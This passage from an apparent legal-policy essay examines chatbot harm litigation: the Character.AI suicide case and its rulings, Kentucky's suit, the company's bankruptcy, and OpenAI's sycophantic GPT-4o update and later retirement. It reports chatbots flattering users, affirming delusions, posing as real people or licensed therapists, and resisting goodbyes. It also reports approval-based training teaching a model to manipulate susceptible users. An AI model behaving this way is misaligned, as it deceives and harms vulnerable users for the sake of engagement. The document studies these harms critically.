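Later evidence suggests that a chatbot's effect depends on who uses it and how. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (November 2026) summarizes research in which AI companions eased loneliness in the moment, while heavy, dependent use could displace human contact and make loneliness worse. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users valued the emotional validation and the chance to rehearse social situations. The study also found, in a comparison without random assignment, that companion users expressed more distress of several kinds. *Living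 with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. A company could monitor this risk, although the prediction doesn't establish cause.

None of these studies tested whether a chatbot can cause psychosis or suicide, the gravest injuries alleged in the lawsuits. No ethics board would let researchers try to induce either. *Position* (August 2026), which argues that companies should train models for users' well-being, makes the connection by argument rather than experiment. It calls sycophancy a "predictable failure mode" of training on approval and cites reported cases in which a chatbot kept affirming a frightened user's delusion. A plaintiff's expert could reasonably make the same argument. The company would answer that this failure may not have been predictable in May 2024, even if it looks predictable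 in 2026.

### What was knowable, and when

The kind of product matters as well as the date. The audit of goodbyes is direct evidence against companion apps but provides little evidence about ChatGPT, and the sycophancy experiments mostly concern general-purpose models. But in the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. After December 2025, the maker of a general assistant could hardly call such use unforeseeable.

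Litigants can also dispute the date of a finding. A plaintiff would date the finding on sycophantic advice to October 2025, when it first became public, while a company might argue that it wasn't established science until *Science* published it five months later.

| Public by | What researchers had shown | Kind of product | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Models tend to agree with users, perhaps partly because of training on approval (Perez, Sharma and their colleagues) | General-purpose models | No measure of the effect on people |
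| March 2023 | Tuning on users' behavior lengthens conversations and brings people back (Irvine and colleagues) | Companion app | No measure of harm |
| November 2024 | Training on approval can teach a model to harm only susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | General-purpose model | Simulated users |
| March 2025 | Heavier use goes with more loneliness and dependence (Fang and colleagues) | ChatGPT | People chose how much to use it |
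| May 2025 | Training on users' hearts can lower safety scores (Han and colleagues) | Meta's general assistant | No measure of users' well-being |
| August 2025 | Many companion apps resist goodbyes, and the tactics delay people (De Freitas and colleagues) | Companion apps | Delays of about a minute, no proven injury |
| September 2025 | Three weeks with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness (Guingrich and Graziano) | Companion app | Only 183 people |
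| October 2025 | Flattering advice makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends (Cheng and colleagues) | General-purpose models | The other chatbot disapproved of the user |
| December 2025 | A warmer chatbot increases attachment without improving well-being (Kirk and colleagues) | General-purpose model made warmer or colder | Short daily sessions for four weeks |
| March 2026 | Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't weaken the effect of flattery (Cheng and colleagues) | General-purpose models | No test of a specific warning |
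| September 2026 | Sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less human contact (*Living with AI Companions*) | AI companions | Prediction, not proof of cause |

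## Character.AI: the first ruling on a companion chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using the Character.AI app for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, too early to use most experiments on chatbots' effects. She relied instead on older warnings, including concerns that Google employees had raised while Character.AI's founders still worked at Google.

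Her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, led to the first ruling on whether a company can be liable for harm from a companion chatbot. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one claim and let the rest go forward (*Order*, 2025). The defendants had asked for dismissal before trial, so Conway had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true.

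### What Garcia alleged

According to Garcia, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped develop LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" such models produce. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI the next year. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

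Users could talk with ready-made characters or create their own. The characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and showed the dots that appear when a person is typing. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. Garcia alleged that the company used her son's personal data to hold his attention so it could collect more data for its models. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also complained of a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". But the allegations Conway summarized were much less specific than Chai's and Meta's descriptions of reward models and A/B tests. Garcia added detail about the app's technical design that July, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

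Setzer mostly talked with chatbots imitating "Game of Thrones" characters, such as Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual, and the Daenerys chatbot asked him to stay faithful to it. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without it. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he could come home to it right then. It encouraged him to come, and he died soon afterwards.

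That last reply is ambiguous evidence of fault, because the exchange could be read as part of a story about a queen and her lover. Garcia had a stronger complaint about the preceding months, when the app allegedly let a boy carry on a romance with a chatbot without adequate safeguards for minors.

### A product, as far as its design goes

Strict liability for a defective design, which requires no proof of knowledge, applies only to products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, as OpenAI has since argued about ChatGPT.

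Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product. The legal summary they follow lists only examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected claims over Dungeons & Dragons and a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. Conway found a closer comparison in a Florida case about the Lyft ride-hailing app. A person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the complaint concerned its design and not any idea it expressed.

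Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The design complaints were that the app didn't confirm ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters behave like people. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of the design claims, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

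This distinction works well for age checks, because a company can add them without changing the chatbot's text. It works less well for human mannerisms, because a chatbot's stutter is part of its text. Conway's reasoning about causation is also very broad. Almost any harmful message depends on some design choice, so a judge who applied the reasoning generously could treat nearly every complaint about content as one about design. Judges in other states may not go as far as Conway did. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl did not let the jury consider the product claims against social media companies.

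### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies' broadest defense was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Its lawyers cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution". They argued that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reports. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of its young male customers.

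The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, but Conway said it needed to explain how the two were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and other devices, and the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech.

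Conway also drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a platform owner's decision to exclude a particular view with an AI tool that determines which posts are "hateful". When the AI tool determines this, it's unclear whether any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output more closely resembled that of the AI tool.

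There are serious objections to this part of the ruling. Barrett was discussing software that removes other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes dialogue that readers understand as they would a novel. People also shape that dialogue, since engineers train the model and users write character descriptions. Conway herself quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a state might be able to forbid chatbots from criticizing the governor without having to satisfy the First Amendment.

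The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court take up the question immediately. The group warned that early decisions about new technologies can shape the law for years, and that delay discourages expression.

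But Garcia could still have won some claims even if the output was speech. The chatbot responded to one boy for ten months, unlike a song, which is the same for every listener. A judge could treat most chatbot conversations as protected speech and still hold a company liable for failing to check ages or for presenting a character as a licensed therapist. FIRE's objection is therefore a strong reason to protect at least some chatbot output, but a weaker reason to dismiss the whole lawsuit.

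### Duty, warnings and deception

The defendants also argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care, because people usually have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. A hospital takes on such a duty when it has custody of a patient, but Garcia conceded that the defendants never had custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care to reduce it. The complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks. Their alleged knowledge therefore helped to establish that they owed Setzer a duty of care, which comes before the question of whether they were careless.

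The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia hadn't alleged that she monitored her son's technology, used parental controls or read the warnings that come with software. Conway knew of no authority requiring a parent to allege a history of heeding warnings, so it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

Garcia would have had to prove more at trial, because in Florida a plaintiff loses a failure-to-warn claim if she didn't read a warning or already knew the risk. She had some good evidence that a warning would have mattered, since she and her son's father took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone when they noticed he was struggling. The company could have answered that he found the phone again, so a warning might not have kept him off the app.

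Garcia also sued under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive practices. Conway let that claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the characters insisted they were real and that her son believed them. Other characters claimed to be licensed therapists, but Garcia didn't specifically allege that her son believed they were licensed. Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim that the company had unfairly enriched itself. Conway wouldn't assume that access to the app was adequate compensation for a child's personal data.

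The claim that failed, intentional infliction of emotional distress, is perhaps the closest to the everyday meaning of exploitation, since it requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless. It failed because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother, who wasn't present. Both reasons are unrelated to what the company knew.

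### What Google allegedly knew

Garcia had two legal theories for holding Google liable, although it did not run the app. Under the first, which required no proof of knowledge, a company can be liable for harm if it supplies a defective component or takes a substantial part in building its component into a defective product. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services.

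The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim required actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, so showing that Google was negligent or reckless in not knowing would not be enough. Conway turned to cases about banks whose customers ran frauds. A bank that merely disregards suspicious account activity doesn't have actual knowledge of the fraud. In one case, however, a bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, and an appeals court held that such facts could support an inference of actual knowledge.

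Conway thought Google was comparable to the bank that had investigated, because of Google's alleged internal reports on LaMDA's defects and its employees' research into the dangers. Google argued that nobody can knowingly assist a product-liability violation, since the violation itself requires no knowledge. Conway disagreed, because Google could still have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

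Garcia alleged that Google gave Character Technologies substantial help by supplying specialized chips and cloud services, and that the app couldn't have existed without them. The Supreme Court had refused in 2023 to hold Twitter liable for aiding terrorists who used the site like anyone else. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

These facts were enough to keep the claim alive. But while reports about LaMDA could show what Google knew about its own unreleased model, they couldn't by themselves show that Google knew another company's app was defective, let alone that it was hurting children. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied having designed or managed the app or any component of it. Google had arguably been cautious in refusing to release LaMDA, but the safety concerns behind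 that decision became part of the case against it.

### What the ruling left undecided

When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the plaintiff can go on to gather evidence. Conway did not find that the app was defective, that anyone had actual knowledge of a danger, or that the app had caused Setzer's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, though it may persuade them. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

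Causation would probably have been the hardest issue at trial. The company could have argued that Setzer's diagnosed mental illness explained his death. But according to Garcia, he became withdrawn only after he started using the app, and was diagnosed after that. Medical and school records might have supported either side.

The law professor Eric Goldman doubted that the ruling would lead to lasting success for plaintiffs. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggested that it might offer "false hope", or that plaintiffs' lawyers might instead "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The industry has survived so far, but Character Technologies is now bankrupt.

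### The chat ban and the settlement

On October 29, 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company as calling its measures "more conservative than our peers". Federal evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, so the company could make this change without giving Garcia an admission to use against it.

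In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle lawsuits filed by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including Garcia. They didn't disclose the terms, according to Dawn. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether Google's reports amounted to actual knowledge, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on Conway's treatment of speech.

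### Kentucky's case about the founders' knowledge

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, the day after the settlement filings. It was the first state to bring a chatbot-harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to warn more than a dozen technology companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies.

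The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could evade the chat ban by entering a false birth date, and that a new feature, Stories, still let minors set up romantic and violent scenes. Its evidence of what the founders knew came largely from public sources. The founders had endorsed safety objectives for LaMDA in a February 2022 paper, and allegedly launched Character.AI that September without finishing the work needed to meet them. In 2023 Shazeer told an interviewer that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything", and that his own plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

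Shazeer was the chief executive, so Kentucky wouldn't have to show that a junior employee's warning had reached him. But he could know that a chatbot can say anything without knowing that it will probably make children dependent or suicidal, so his remarks are better evidence that he knowingly took an uncertain risk.

Kentucky also got the order of events wrong in one of its arguments. It alleged that the founders left Google despite knowing of the controversy over Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, but Lemoine made that claim publicly in June 2022, seven months after they had left. The controversy could be relevant only to what they knew when they launched the app.

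Kentucky asked for an injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)). No court appears to have decided the case as of early December. Other states and foreign regulators have opened investigations.

### Bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By its own account, legal pressure contributed to the bankruptcy, but these statements don't show how much.

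The company announced the results of its bankruptcy auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that the company remove its characters, bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

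Before the auction, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. If Kentucky is right about false birth dates, however, some children's chats may be in accounts registered to adults. Jones argued for pausing the sale until the court knew whether the company had been entitled to collect the data behind its models (*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). Jones also noted that a character posing as a therapist had promised testers that whatever they shared would stay private.

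### Deterrence and documents after bankruptcy

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unsettled injury claims generally have to share the company's remaining assets with other unsecured creditors, unless insurance covers their claims. States can usually continue cases that protect the public, but they can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy.

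The two winning bids total about $52 million, barely more than the lower bound on the company's debts. An award the size of Kaley's $6 million would take more than a tenth of that total, and New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta is more than seven times as large. A startup with few assets therefore has little financial reason to care whether the harm it causes will cost $100 million or $10 billion, since it can pay neither. The risk of losing their stakes does deter investors, but they may have been paid before the lawsuits arrive. Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, and its founders returned to Google as part of the deal.

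When a company can't pay, claims against its business partners and founders matter more, and the pause on lawsuits against the company doesn't ordinarily protect them. But an aiding claim against a wealthy partner fails unless the partner actually knew of the wrongdoing, and a component-part claim works only if the partner helped build the product.

Bankruptcy can make internal documents easier to get. Creditors can ask the court to let them question a company's officers and examine its records, sometimes more broadly than ordinary discovery allows. If the court appoints a trustee to take over the company, the trustee can waive its attorney-client privilege, as the Supreme Court held in 1985. But managers usually stay in charge in this kind of bankruptcy, and nobody had requested a trustee when Character Technologies filed.

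Some evidence may also be lost. Employees who remember why the company made a decision will leave, and a buyer has little reason to keep old safety tests unless a court orders it to. The children's chats are a harder problem because they are intensely private but are also the best record of how the app treated the children. The company has said those chats won't go to Smirks and Pangs, but it didn't explain in its announcement who will keep them or whether anyone will delete them.

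## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself published some of the evidence about ChatGPT, whereas outsiders learned what the tobacco companies and Meta knew mostly through leaks and lawsuits. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model flattered people absurdly. When one user jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI explained the mistake in two public posts within a week of the withdrawal. Its employees later told reporters about warnings the posts had left out or played down.

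### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. It acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could "cause distress". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including accuracy, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

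To see how this can happen, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins on the main signal alone, but if approval counts for 40% of the total, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to flatter.

OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users. Automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

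OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained on social media over the weekend, as Nolan (2025) reported. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when the A/B test results were good.

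These admissions are credible because they hurt the company. But OpenAI also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and its employees have since given a different account.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Staff called the April version HH. In A/B tests, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

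The two accounts might be compatible if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing. A plaintiff would want to read the messages, because a complaint that HH was annoying is much less damaging than a warning that it could hurt someone.

In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had also received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for problems like fraud, but not for psychological distress.

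The same month, OpenAI and MIT published the study linking heavy use with loneliness and dependence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months. Their criticism was fair, but a break reminder is easy to add, and a company can reasonably do so on weak evidence.

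Some employees had worried about dependence years earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika was running on OpenAI's technology, and staff argued over whether to allow it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found some answers dangerous. Krueger told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

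*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes the longer history of the training method. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them. According to people who worked on the model, engineers kept using the data in later updates even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

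Both newspapers also reported that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was called GG, was sycophantic too. According to the Times, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, although Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

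### Return visits and growth targets

OpenAI denies that it tries to keep people talking. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came for, and that spending less time there was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. But it also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was useful.

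The reporting doesn't contradict the denial about time spent, but it does show that OpenAI optimized for engagement in the sense used here, because the company trained on user approval and tracked return visits. By April 2025, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team, and employees could see on internal dashboards how GPT-4o affected daily use. One person who worked on the model described the effect of training on users' choices as a "'wow' bump".

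The company also had ambitious growth targets. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that weekly users had grown from 500 million at the end of March 2025 to almost 700 million in early August. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI missed its target of one billion by the end of 2025. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition, and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

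A growth target is relevant to motive, especially if a manager rejected a safeguard because it would reduce return visits, but it doesn't prove that anyone knowingly accepted harm to reach it. It isn't clear that the break reminder was rejected for that reason, because employees gave a different reason for their doubts.

### The October estimates and the safeguards

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

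Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Altman had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Using that figure, The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million fell into each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total could be between 1.2 million and almost 3 million.

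The estimates are very uncertain because OpenAI was looking for rare events. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the whole psychosis figure. The estimates indicate how many vulnerable people OpenAI may have been serving, which affects how much care it should have taken. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any group of 800 million people will include many who are psychotic or suicidal. OpenAI also made the estimates after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

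By then OpenAI had trained its newer default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians, expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun reminding people to take breaks, and started redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models. Clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and other serious symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance.

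The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but outside experts also thought GPT-5 was safer. A Stanford team testing it with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI said it had since improved its safeguards in long conversations.

### Retiring GPT-4o

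OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users said the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, so the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

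The announcement didn't mention harm. But To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a licensed Wall Street Journal article, reports that officials gave another reason in internal meetings: the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could still build on the model.

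Some users thought the retirement was harmful. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and called getting rid of it "evil". Such accounts are a good reason to retire the model gradually, though they don't show that it was safe for other people.

The timeline below gives the source for each event. It includes two allegations from *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide before HH came out.

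| Date | Event | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Staff debate users' dependence on Replika, and the two companies part ways | Press report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, allegedly after cutting months of planned safety testing to one week | Allegation about the testing (*Raine v. OpenAI*) |
| March 2025 | Executives receive strange emails from users, and the study of heavy use appears | Press report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) |
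| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies; his parents allege that GPT-4o's design contributed | Allegation about the cause (*Raine v. OpenAI*) |
| Before April 24, 2025 | The Model Behavior team objects to HH | Press report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries); OpenAI confirms that some testers felt it was off |
| April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI releases HH | Company statement (OpenAI) |
| April 27–29, 2025 | OpenAI changes the model's instructions, then restores the earlier version | Company statement (OpenAI) |
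| Spring 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigns more resources to the problem | Press report (Schechner and colleagues) |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI says GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency, and introduces break reminders | Company statement (OpenAI) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which soon returns for subscribers | Company statement (OpenAI) and press report (To Vima) |
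| October 2025 | Turley declares a "Code Orange" over competition | Press report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates of users in distress | Company statement (OpenAI) |
| Late October 2025 | Altman says GPT-4o was harming some users | Press report of a public remark (To Vima) |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Company statement (OpenAI) |

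### Before the release

On April 24, OpenAI was somewhere between the two hypothetical companies described at the start. Its testers had objected to the update, but as far as the public record shows, they had described odd behavior, not injuries.

A design-defect claim wouldn't depend on those objections. For a failure-to-warn claim under the known-or-knowable standard, a plaintiff could cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues, published five months before the update, in which a model trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to manipulate susceptible users. OpenAI had just added ratings of this kind to its own training. The company would answer that the users in the experiment were simulated and that scientists hadn't yet recognized flattery as a cause of psychosis or suicide. That answer is strong for those two harms but weaker for bad advice, since researchers had known for years that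 chatbots tended to agree with users.

Negligence is a better claim for the plaintiff. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and told its own models to avoid it, but released HH without a test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could respond that one competitor's test doesn't set the industry standard, and that it had used automated tests, expert testers and a trial with real users. It could also argue that a company that held back every update that felt slightly off might release very few. A jury could accept that defense of the release and still find OpenAI careless for having no sycophancy test.

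Conscious disregard would be hard to prove, because a feeling that something was off falls well short of awareness of a probable danger. The Slack messages could change this if they contain predictions of harm to vulnerable users and a decision-maker read them. On the public evidence, the release looks like an honest error, though possibly a negligent one.

### The day of the rollback

By Monday, April 28, OpenAI knew that HH was sycophantic, and the next day it said publicly that such behavior could cause distress. A plaintiff could argue that this knowledge gave OpenAI a duty to warn users after the sale. The company could reach its users directly, but it explained the problem on its website, where most of them probably never saw the explanation.

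OpenAI's defense is strongest on its decision to restore the earlier version. It acted within four days, whereas Harvester took 25 years to write to its tractor customers. Returning quickly to a version it had already tested was sensible, since the company still needed time to find out what had gone wrong. Its engineers couldn't reasonably have been expected to build and test a less agreeable model over a weekend.

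The plaintiff would reply that OpenAI had fixed only part of the problem, since GG, the version it restored, was sycophantic too. The company told users that GG was "more balanced". That was probably true compared with HH, but it could have led them to think the problem was solved. Altman's public remark about more than one update makes it harder to argue that the company was hiding GG's flaws. OpenAI could also have known that GG flattered people without knowing that it was making some of them ill, although the March emails gave it a reason to check.

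The version a plaintiff blames also matters for causation. HH was available for only about five days, so it can't explain an illness that developed over months. Nor can it explain Adam Raine's death on April 11, which happened before its release. Most plaintiffs will have to blame other versions of GPT-4o, but they can still use the HH documents to help show what OpenAI knew about its training methods and how it made decisions.

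### Six months later

By late October 2025, there was little serious doubt that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was harming some users. Its chief executive had called GPT-4o "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI also had evidence from clinicians that GPT-5 gave fewer bad replies, but it still offered GPT-4o to people who paid at least $20 a month.

These facts make a claim of conscious disregard plausible but not easy to prove. OpenAI had replaced the default model, consulted clinicians and started redirecting sensitive conversations. It kept GPT-4o for adults who had specifically asked for it, after its first attempt to remove the model upset many of them. The two sides would also disagree about whether the danger was "probable", because the risk to any one subscriber may have been tiny, but the model was likely to harm someone among so many. OpenAI would have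 a stronger defense if it had shown a clear warning to everyone who selected GPT-4o, which would have taken very little effort.

The argument for culpable delay is probably strongest for the months between the rollback and August. A user might have become delusional in July 2025 while talking to GPT-4o for hours a day. The model was still the default, so this user hadn't chosen it over a safer one. Restoring a sycophantic version was excusable as an emergency measure in April, but by July OpenAI had had more than two months to correct the sycophancy or warn people. It also hadn't yet implemented its researchers' idea for break reminders. By the end of July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was comparing the company's public statements on sycophancy with what it had done.

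OpenAI would answer that it was working on the problem throughout. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a presentation to staff on protecting vulnerable users, and safer models take time to build. That reasonably explains why GPT-5 didn't arrive until August, but not why there was no simple warning.

A user who became ill in November would have better evidence of what OpenAI knew. But the claim would be weakened because the user would have been paying for GPT-4o and selecting it from a menu, and OpenAI could point to the safer default and its other protections.

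OpenAI still trains on users' preferences. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. The company says it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The method isn't necessarily unsafe, but if it produced another dangerously sycophantic model, OpenAI couldn't plausibly claim that it hadn't foreseen the risk.

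The public still hasn't seen the Slack messages about HH. They may be among the records on sycophancy and user retention that 42 state attorneys general demanded from OpenAI on June 12, 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

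## The lawsuits against OpenAI

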